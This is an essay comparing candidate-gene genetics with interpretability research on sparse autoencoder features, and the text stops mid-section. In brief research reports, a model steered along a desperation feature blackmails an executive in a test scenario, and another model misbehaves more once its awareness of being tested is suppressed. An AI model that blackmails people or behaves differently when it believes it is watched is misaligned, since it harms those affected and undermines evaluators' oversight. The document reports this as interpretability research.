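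Geneticists have studied interactions between pairs of genes most thoroughly in yeast. By 2016, Michael Costanzo and colleagues had made more than 23 million double mutants and found about 900,000 interactions, in which the yeast grew better or worse than expected from the single mutants. A dictionary with 65,000 entries has about 2 billion pairs, but only a small fraction of the entries are active on any one token. If 100 are active, they form 4,950 pairs, so a researcher could test all of them for one token in one prompt, though the same pair could interact differently in another prompt.

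## Association, labels and causes

Researchers usually use association to choose which genes or features to test by removing them. Geneticists look for variants that are more common in people with a trait, and network researchers look for features that are active on text about a concept. Either association can be strong and show up again in new data even if the variant or feature has no effect.

### Neighbors and ancestors

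Linkage disequilibrium can make a variant look important just because it is near one that affects the trait. If a causal variant explains a share q of the trait's variance, a neighbor whose squared correlation with it is r² will seem to explain about r²q, even if the neighbor has no effect. By chance, the neighbor can even get a higher z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Suppose the causal variant's expected z-score is 7. A neighbor with an r² of 0.8 will score higher about one time in 20, and a neighbor with an r² of 0.95 about one time in five. If two variants always occur together, no sample is large enough to separate their effects.

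Population structure can produce an association even with a variant on an unrelated chromosome. Hamer and Sirota (2000), in *Beware the chopsticks gene*, describe an imaginary geneticist who asks several hundred students how often they eat with chopsticks and then tests their DNA. One genetic marker accounts for nearly half of the variation in chopstick use, and the result replicates at another university. The marker is in an immune system gene whose alleles differ in frequency between Asian and white students, and the two groups differ in chopstick use for cultural reasons.

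Suppose that 80% of one group carry an allele and 90% use chopsticks. In another group of the same size, 20% carry the allele and 10% use chopsticks. Within each group, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to use chopsticks. But in the combined sample, 74% of carriers use chopsticks, compared with 26% of non-carriers. Replication would not expose the error if the new sample had the same mixture of groups, because it would give the same result.

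In 2005, geneticists compared tall and short European Americans and found a strong association between height and a variant in LCT, the gene for the enzyme that digests milk sugar. The variant's frequency ranges from about 20% to 80% across Europe, and average height also varies. The association became much weaker when the geneticists matched tall and short people by European ancestry, and they found none among Poles or Scandinavians.

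Hamer and Sirota had described two remedies. One was to test 15 to 20 unrelated markers, which should also be associated with the trait if population structure is to blame. This check can be weak. In the LCT case, the geneticists had tested 178 variants with the standard methods and found no sign of a problem. The other remedy was to compare relatives. A parent with two different alleles passes on each with a probability of one half, whatever the family's ancestry, so an allele that affected children inherit more often than that is probably linked to a real cause. Comparing relatives requires a larger sample. For a variant that explains 5% of a trait's variance, Hamer and Sirota calculated that researchers would need 152 unrelated people, 432 siblings or 651 members of parent-and-child trios. They also noted that people often blamed population structure when candidate gene findings failed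 to replicate, but that hardly anyone had proved it was the cause.

### The wrong gene for obesity

Even a genuine association can lead researchers to the wrong gene. In 2007 geneticists linked obesity to variants inside a gene called FTO, and no other region has a stronger association with obesity. The region has 89 common variants within about 47,000 letters of DNA, and Europeans nearly always inherit them together. None of the variants changes a protein. Geneticists had reason to suspect FTO, because changing its activity alters the weight of mice, but nobody could show that the variants affected FTO.

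In 2014 researchers found that the region physically touches the start of another gene, IRX3, which is hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away. In human brain samples, the obesity variants were associated with the activity of IRX3 but not of FTO. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25% to 30% less than normal.

Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, then looked for the variant responsible and the cells in which it acts. The team used maps of 127 cell types to narrow the search to the precursors of fat cells, where part of the region acts as an unusually long switch for other genes. Of eight candidate genes, only IRX3 and its neighbor IRX5 differed in activity between precursors from people with and without the risk alleles. The team then compared the DNA with that of other species and singled out one of the 89 variants, which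 lies in a stretch that has changed little during evolution. If the letter there is T, a protein called ARID5B can attach and reduce the switch's activity. If it is C, the protein can't attach, IRX3 and IRX5 become about twice as active, and the cells tend to store fat instead of burning it for heat.

The best evidence came from changing that one letter from C to T in a patient's cells and leaving the other 88 variants unchanged. IRX3 and IRX5 became less active, and heat production rose sevenfold. No statistical analysis of those populations could have established this, because the variant is perfectly correlated with the one that had the strongest association in earlier studies.

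The experiment measured heat production in cultured cells, not body weight. *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* reports that researchers later deleted the DNA around the variant in mice, and the mice gained less weight on a high-fat diet. It is less clear that FTO is irrelevant. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* calls the gene a bystander and argues that the gene nearest to an associated variant is often the wrong one. But *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans* (Laber and Cox, 2015) points out that mice with a disabled FTO gene have similar changes in their fat tissue, and that other variants in the region might matter too.

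Geneticists often look for the gene behind a trait by checking which gene's activity is associated with the same variants as the trait. The overlap may be a coincidence, as in statistical pleiotropy, and *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function* describes tests for this. The method can also miss the right gene if the variant changes its activity in only a few cells. Claussnitzer and colleagues saw no difference in IRX3 or IRX5 activity in whole fat tissue, because the fat-cell precursors where the effect occurs make up a small part of it.

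### A strong association is not a large effect

Even if every association led to the right gene, the strongest one might not lead to the most important gene, as Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) found in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*. They compared GWAS with the burden test, which pools all the rare variants that disable a gene and tests whether people who carry any of them differ in the trait. Across 209 traits in the UK Biobank, only 480 of the 1,852 significant burden results were in the top GWAS regions. For height, the gene NPR2 ranked second in the burden test, but its region ranked 243rd in the GWAS. The region around HHIP ranked third in the GWAS, with p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but had essentially no burden signal.

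The explanation starts from the familiar formula for variance explained. The strength of a burden result depends on γ₁²p(1−p), where γ₁ is the effect of disabling the gene on the trait under study and p is the combined frequency of the disabling variants. Natural selection keeps p low for genes with large effects on any trait that matters for survival or reproduction. In Spence and colleagues' model, the expected strength is therefore proportional to:

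L × γ₁² / (γ₁² + γ₂² + … + γₜ²)

Here L is the number of places where a mutation could disable the gene, and the sum covers all the traits that matter. Suppose that disabling one gene changes height by 1 unit and nothing else, while disabling another gene with the same L changes height and four other traits by 2 units each. The second gene has four times the squared effect on height, but height accounts for a fifth of its total squared effect across traits, so its burden result for height should be a fifth as strong as the first gene's.

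GWAS tests variants instead of genes, so it can find a gene with many effects through a variant that changes the gene's activity in only one tissue. But chance affects its results more, because each variant's frequency drifts at random over the generations. The model assumes that selection favors intermediate trait values. To check the model, Spence and colleagues examined nine traits that each have one clearly relevant tissue, and found stronger burden results for genes active mainly in that tissue.

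Researchers who rank features by association have a similar problem, even though selection of this kind doesn't act on features. One cause of the problem is the way they choose labels.

### Labels that change with the text

A feature's label usually describes the passages that activate the feature, so it summarizes associations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much such a label can depend on the choice of passages. They gave BERT, a language model from Google, sentences from four collections and looked at the ten that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about what songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Someone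 who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing label.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. When they tried random directions in activation space, two people independently saw a pattern in the top sentences in 82% of cases, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. Random directions show patterns partly because BERT gives sentences with similar meanings similar activations. The sentences farthest along any direction are often close to one another, so they share a theme whether or not the direction means anything. The theme changes between collections because each collection occupies its own region of activation space.

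As with population structure, the result depends on which groups are in the sample. More questions from the same website would have confirmed the song label, just as the other university confirmed the chopsticks gene. Testing a label on several kinds of text helps, and an SAE's directions are more likely to have a meaning than random ones. But even a label that is accurate on every kind of text describes only what activates the feature.

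### Two features for green

An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a feature's label can be correct but reveal little about the feature's effects. The researchers asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and found two similar features. Both were active on the same token in similar layers, were strongly active on examples about green in computer code, and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A had no effect.

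The researchers then looked at which later features each feature promotes or suppresses. They calculated these connections from the weights and gave more importance to feature pairs that tend to be active together, so that connections the model seldom uses would count for less. Feature A was connected to features for writing colors as hex codes, the six-character codes programmers use. Feature B was connected to features for naming colors in many languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that A should matter for a different question, such as what the hex value of green is. When the researchers asked the model that question and inhibited A, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

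To see whether connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models, ranked the candidates using different information. The score is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

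| Information about each feature | Average score | Equivalent place in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Strongest examples and directly promoted words | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Strongest examples and later features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers chose features with similar descriptions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often labels mislead in general. Connections helped modestly, but ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

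The researchers also tested the method on a safety problem using the blackmail scenario from the research on emotion vectors. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model blackmail the executive when strengthened. A monitor that tracked every feature with "desperation" in its label would therefore mostly detect discussion of desperation.

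### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the gap between what activates a feature and what it does, using 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma 2. For each feature, they calculated the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes, ignoring the layers between the feature and the output. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score is roughly how much more likely the model is to continue "In my experience," with a token from the list when they force the feature to a high value.

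Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores in the last third. An early-layer feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Forcing it to a high value made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature that promoted the word "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

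Choosing features by their output score improves steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier SAE results on a steering benchmark, but only part of it came from filtering, because their scores were already higher than the earlier ones before they filtered out any features. Filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored above 1.07 in both.

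Features in the middle layers tended to have low scores of both kinds. They may still affect the output, because the output score only measures whether a feature promotes the tokens on its list. A feature that acts through several later features, as feature A does when the model writes a hex code, could easily score low, and its connections would be more informative than its score.

Statistical rankings have the same weakness as labels. Researchers often steer with the features whose activity differs most between examples with and without the desired behavior. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the top 100 features by such rankings, kept the first 50 and replaced the rest with random choices from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original 100. Liu and colleagues think feature splitting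 is part of the reason, because it can produce features with similar directions but very different ranks. Adding features with directions similar to the top ones improved the success rate by less than two percentage points in most of their comparisons, but by more than four in two.

These similar entries resemble variants in linkage disequilibrium less than the two green features do. Editing a harmless neighbor of a causal variant does not change the trait, but steering with one feature also adds some of any other feature with a similar direction, so steering with either one could work. Features A and B were active together but had different effects, which is much closer to the problem geneticists face.

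### Why networks have the easier task

Fine-mapping, the standard statistical remedy for linkage disequilibrium, estimates the probability that each variant in a region is the cause. If ten variants fit the data equally well, each gets about 10%. Data from populations with different patterns of linkage disequilibrium may shorten the list, but confirming the cause requires editing the DNA of cells or disabling genes in animals. For FTO, eight years passed between the first association and the experiment that edited the DNA letter.

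A network researcher can skip most of this by ablating a feature and rerunning the prompt. This compares the model with itself, so ancestry has no counterpart in the experiment. Arad and colleagues' output score takes one forward pass per feature, so researchers can calculate it for a whole dictionary. Geneticists have one advantage when they have only associations. A person's height can't change the alleles they were born with, whereas a feature may be active because of something the model has already written.

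The experiments are so easy that researchers have little excuse for making claims based on labels alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* distinguishes three levels of evidence: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a researcher can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request. The activations then contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, they affect refusal on the prompts tested, though other mechanisms could also produce refusals. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes",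 which some researchers may not intend causally.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about networks unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest claims, since a researcher can rerun a prompt without feature B and see what the model would have answered. It is harder to know what the removed direction represents or whether the result holds for other prompts. FEGA found that the same removal often has a different effect on other prompts.

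An intervention can also mislead by making the network do something it never normally does. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned about this for methods that search for a direction and then replace the activation along it. Suppose an activation has two parts, x and y. On ordinary text, x is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. Later layers would respond to y, but y is always 0 on ordinary text. The direction halfway between x and y therefore tracks the concept. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt with the concept to a prompt without it changes the second prompt's activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because of y. The direction passes both tests even though the network uses neither part to represent the concept.

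Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can also meet Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion, and that the examples Makelov et al. found came from how they trained and evaluated the method. In the simple case above, a researcher could tell whether the explanation is an illusion by changing x and y separately. Changing x alone would have no effect, and recording y on ordinary text would show that it never varies.

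## False positives and the controls that exposed them

The genetic marker for chopstick use really was associated with the trait, although the cause was cultural. But many of the associations that candidate gene researchers published were probably due to chance, and the field took about two decades to establish this. Researchers who search large dictionaries for features run a similar risk, because for almost any concept, some of the tens of thousands of entries will seem to fit.

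### The serotonin transporter and depression

Researchers had good reason to suspect the serotonin transporter gene, the most famous candidate gene for depression. Common antidepressants act on the transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between brain cells. A stretch of DNA called 5-HTTLPR helps control the gene. It comes in a short and a long version, and the short one makes the gene less active. This variant is common and was easy to measure before cheap DNA chips existed, but early studies gave conflicting results about whether it affects depression.

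In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues suggested that the short allele might matter only under stress. They followed 847 young New Zealanders of European descent and counted stressful events, such as money or housing problems, between the ages of 21 and 26. Among people with four or more events, 33% of those with a short allele became depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long alleles. (Kendler used this study in his argument about contingency.)

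That comparison depended on very few people. Only 29 participants had two long alleles and four or more events, so 17% is about 5 people. The other group had 91 people, of whom about 30 became depressed. A simple test comparing the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.1. The researchers' analysis used the whole sample, and its p-values for four measures of depression ranged from 0.01 to 0.056. They also warned against speculating about clinical uses before anyone had replicated the result.

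The study had more than 8,000 citations by 2018, according to *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019). By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists five meta-analyses of the direct effect of 5-HTTLPR's length, three of which were significant.

A 2011 review by Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller showed how unreliable this kind of research was. It covered 103 psychiatric studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment. Border and colleagues report that 96% of the new findings were significant, but only 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier ones were. Replication attempts that found nothing had larger samples than those that succeeded. The median sample was 345 people, whereas a study would need about 34,100 to have an 80% chance of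 detecting, at p < 0.05, the strongest variant in a 2018 GWAS of depression, which had an odds ratio of 1.044. Studies a hundredth of that size could hardly have succeeded 96% of the time unless the effects were far larger or many failures went unpublished.

Many of the publications were also not independent of each other. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* reviewed 315 papers on such interactions and found that about 70% used samples that other papers had used too.

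### Two large tests

Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, tried to settle whether the short allele changes the effect of stress on depression. They invited every group that had published on the question and had suitable data, and published their analysis plan in advance. The groups ran the same code on 31 data sets with 38,802 people. Stress strongly increased the risk of depression, but the short allele did not significantly change this effect in any subgroup or under any definition of stress or depression. The researchers concluded that any interaction must be modest and limited to particular situations.

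Border and colleagues then tested 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. For the 16 genes with one especially well-studied variant, they set a lenient p-value threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Across eight measures of depression, only one variant passed, on one measure. This is roughly what chance would produce, since 128 tests of variants with no effect would yield 0.4 passes on average. None of about 500 tests for interactions with trauma or poverty passed. The lowest p-value for a direct effect of 5-HTTLPR was 0.14. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

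Some supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies miss real effects because they measure depression and stress crudely. Border and colleagues tested this by simulation. Even if half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma had been decided by coin toss, they would almost certainly have detected an effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of finding. To check that their method could detect real effects, they also tested the top 16 regions from a GWAS in a separate sample. Three passed the same threshold, within the two to seven they had expected.

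In University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), Keller stresses that depression is nonetheless heritable, through very many variants that each have a tiny effect. One of the 18 genes, DRD2, was significant in one of the two main data sets, and 5-HTTLPR might have an effect too small to find. Researchers were wrong to believe that a few well-chosen genes had large effects.

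Results for other diseases were similar. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) found more than 600 published associations between common variants and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of these at least three times, and only 6 had replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 had been replicated at least once. A false association has only a 23% chance of reaching p < 0.05 in at least one of five further studies, so selective publication probably contributed, or some of these associations were real but weak. In 2017 Emma Johnson and colleagues used the largest GWAS of schizophrenia at the time to compare the best-studied candidate genes with sets of other genes. They found that the candidates were no more associated with schizophrenia than the other sets were. A few candidates were significantly associated with it, but many genes that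 nobody had proposed had stronger associations.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose 20 of 20,000 genes affect a disease, and researchers test all 20,000 at p < 0.05 with an 80% chance of detecting each real effect. They find 16 of the 20. They also get false hits from 5% of the other 19,980 genes, or 999, so only 1.6% of the 1,015 hits are real.

Choosing genes on biological grounds should improve these odds, but not by enough. If a chosen gene is ten times as likely to matter as a random one, 10 out of every 1,000 chosen genes matter. Researchers would find 8 of them, along with about 50 false hits. If small samples reduced the chance of detection to 10%, they would find only 1, and 98% of the hits would be false. The comparisons with other genes suggest that the popular candidates were not even ten times as likely to matter.

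Replication and stricter thresholds work much better. The table continues the first example. In each replication, a false hit has a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction.

| Requirement | Real hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 once | 16 | 999 | 1.6% |
| One successful replication | 12.8 | 25 | 34% |
| Two successful replications | 10.2 | 0.6 | 94% |
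| p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ once, in a larger sample | 16 | 0.001 | Nearly 100% |

The replication rows assume that researchers repeat the same test and publish whatever they find. Candidate gene researchers could usually choose among several measures of depression, kinds of stress and ways of grouping alleles. With 20 independent ways to test a false hypothesis, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 64%. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent review of candidate genes and exercise, warns of this flexibility and of modest samples.

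A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is a million times stricter than 0.05, but keeping an 80% chance of detection requires only about five times as many people. P-values shrink very quickly as an estimated effect moves away from zero, so the estimate has to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2. The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. Geneticists still needed huge samples because the real effects were so small, so they pooled data from many research groups.

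Real associations also became clearer as the samples grew, whereas evidence for the candidate genes had become more confusing with each additional study. The strongest association between a common variant and schizophrenia had a p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ in about 7,000 people, barely below the significance threshold, and 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ in about 150,000.

### Searching a dictionary for a concept

A researcher who searches 65,536 features for one that matches a concept has the same multiple-testing problem as one who searches the genome for genes that affect a trait. If none of the features is related to the concept, about 3,277 will pass at p < 0.05 by chance. Dividing 0.05 by the number of features gives a threshold of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which would remove nearly all of these false positives.

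Picking the feature that best matches a concept can also produce false positives, even without p-values. If the features are independent and unrelated to the concept, the best of the 65,536 will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with it across 100 passages, but only about 0.04 across 10,000. Network researchers can solve this problem far more easily than geneticists could because text is plentiful.

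Testing on more text does not rule out matches that are real but uninformative. Suppose French text shifts a model's activations in a certain direction. Any random direction that overlaps slightly with it will also tend to detect French, in new text as well as old. A feature with that random direction would replicate perfectly even though the SAE had discovered nothing. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to compare the SAE's dictionary with a random one, much as geneticists needed to compare candidate genes with other genes.

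### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built several such dictionaries, each with 73,728 entries, for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the "frozen decoder" version, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed, and the encoder learned when to use them. In the "frozen encoder" version, the detecting directions were random and fixed, and training adjusted the rest. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the dictionary's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

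The best of these baselines scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs. On interpretability, which measures how well labels predict where features are active, the baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. On sparse probing, which measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, they scored 0.69 and 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. On causal editing, which measures whether one fact (such as the country Paris is in) can be changed without changing others, they scored 0.73 and 0.72.

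These figures come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder produced the ones for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder the one for probing. The averages over three runs of one SAE design show a more mixed picture:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
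| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen decoder also has plenty of room to learn, so it is less random than it sounds. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept's direction can turn until it has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept and still keep 0.8 with its starting point, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of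 0.31 with the concept, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

Both versions of the frozen decoder had a fully trained encoder, which determines when a feature is active, so it is not very surprising that the soft-frozen version produced features that were easy to label. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, but this result is more worrying because the directions that detected these features were random.

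The editing test has its own weakness because it gives partial credit to edits that do nothing. Its score is the average of two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

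Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. In the more realistic setting, where some directions were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found mostly the common directions, as the theory of atomic features would predict. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none.

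This shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary. The percentages may not apply to language models, whose features are not independent and share many more dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the synthetic data, because partly random versions of TopK also scored well on Gemma. But if the scores don't reveal whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't be evidence that TopK failed to find them.

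### Features from an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then scored the labels of 100 features from each SAE with a similar interpretability test.

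The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the trained model a new random vector for each word every time it appeared. Scores fell almost to the level of guessing, so the scoring method can identify when features have no pattern at all.

A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it processes the same word in much the same way each time. A feature for the word "bridge" can therefore be accurate even if the network has learned nothing about bridges. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity, which is higher when the activity is spread over more words. It is 0 if all the activity is on one word and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers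 of the trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but it was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way.

### What defenders of SAEs can answer

Both papers show that the usual scores cannot establish that the network learned or uses a feature, but neither shows that no features are real. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Border and colleagues could draw a stronger conclusion about candidate genes because they tested the proposed effects directly.

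Some earlier controls also favored SAEs. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues found interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap narrows in larger language models, and that chess concepts may not be rare in the way words are.

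Another defense is that features are meaningful in groups, even if individual features are not. Korznikov and colleagues answer that most uses of SAEs label or steer features one at a time, and that the best baselines came within 3% to 8% of trained SAEs even when probing with five features. But in the table, the error rate rises from about 15% for trained SAEs to 20% for the baselines, which is a third more mistakes.

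The best reply may be that trained features partly recur with a new seed. If two soft-frozen dictionaries start from unrelated random directions, and an entry in each turns as far as it can toward the same concept, the similarity between those two entries would be only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Paulo and Belrose required a similarity of 0.7 and still found that 30% to 42% of entries matched. Those entries must have moved well away from their random starting points toward something in the activations. This doesn't show that the network learned what they moved toward, though, since a random network could also yield the same word features every time.

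### Equivalent reforms

Most of the reforms that rescued genetics have an equivalent for features:

| Source of false positives | Reform in genetics | Equivalent for features |
|---|---|---|
| Many tests | A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Divide 0.05 by the number of features searched |
| Small samples | Pooled data from many groups | More passages, from several kinds of text |
| Flexible analysis | Plans published in advance | Fix the label and the test before looking at new text |
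| Selective reporting | Results for every variant | Scores for randomly chosen features as well as the best ones |
| No baseline | Comparison with other genes | Partly random dictionaries and random networks |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, preferably with several seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. Heap and colleagues want comparisons with random networks to become routine. The ablation experiment by Hoang and colleagues already included a similar control.

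Steering needs a similar control. The editing test can transfer many features at once, so a good score doesn't show that any one feature has the effect its label suggests. Researchers could steer with well-labeled features from a frozen-encoder dictionary, one at a time, and count how often the output changes as the label predicts. If the labels predicted the changes nearly as often as they do for a trained dictionary, demonstrations like the Golden Gate Bridge one would be much weaker evidence that SAEs find the network's own concepts.

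## What stayed useful once the one-to-one map was given up

The large tests found no single gene for depression. Even without a separate gene for each trait, geneticists can identify promising drug targets, predict who is likely to fall ill and work out which groups of genes act together. Network researchers do similar things with features, and in several cases they have checked whether a simpler tool would work as well.

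### Targets for drugs

The protein from the PCSK9 gene makes liver cells destroy the receptors that clear LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that 2.6% of the Black participants in a long-running American heart study carried a mutation that disables one copy of the gene. These carriers had 28% less LDL cholesterol on average and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. The same group described a healthy woman with no working copy, which suggested that blocking the protein would probably be safe. Two drugs that block it reached the market in 2015.

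Many genes and habits affect the risk of heart disease, so PCSK9 is not "the gene for" it. But a gene can be a good drug target even if it doesn't explain the disease, as long as changing it changes the disease and doesn't do too much else.

*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier, but the wider record is also encouraging. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated that drug programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. About 10% of clinical programs end in approval. If one program in ten had genetic support, the success rates would be about 22% with support and 9% without it, so most supported programs would still fail.

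The advantage grew with confidence about which gene was causal, but hardly depended on the size of the genetic effect. This makes sense because a drug can change a protein's activity far more than a common variant does. For example, common variants near the gene HMGCR have small effects on cholesterol, but statins, which block the protein that gene encodes, often lower LDL cholesterol by 30% or more.

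All of these estimates come from past programs, many of which did not start from genetic evidence, so a company that follows genetics from the start might gain more or less. *ct-validation*, which offers open software for such comparisons, notes that the figure of 2.6 is hard to reproduce because it depends on proprietary data. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support, but showing an advantage would also require the corresponding share for drugs that failed.

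### Features as targets

In November 2025 Anthropic described a feature with a similarly strong effect. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and the model got every one right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 right answers). Steering a single refusal feature in the negative direction brought it back to 93% (120 right answers). This is good evidence that the behavior depends on that feature, though no developer would want to use the steering as a treatment, since it makes the model more helpful to people with bad intentions.

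Researchers can find a useful target without a dictionary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehavior rate of 0% in Anthropic's pre-release tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that SAEs did no better.

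### Scores and probes

Polygenic scores can predict a trait well without explaining it. The score from Yengo and colleagues' map predicts height well, though nobody knows how most of its variants affect height. In 2018 Amit Khera and colleagues used a score to identify the 8% of people who had more than three times the normal risk of coronary artery disease. This group is 20 times as large as the group who carry a rare mutation with a comparable effect.

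A score can predict well for reasons that have little to do with a person's own biology. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data on 3 million people to build a score that explained 12% to 16% of the variation in years of schooling. Only about half of the score's association with schooling remained after they accounted for the parents' scores. Parents' alleles can affect a child's schooling through the home they provide, even if the child doesn't inherit those alleles. A doctor can still use a score to decide who needs earlier screening if it predicts well in the patient's population, but the score is a poor guide to what a drug should target.

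The counterpart in networks is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation:

score = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

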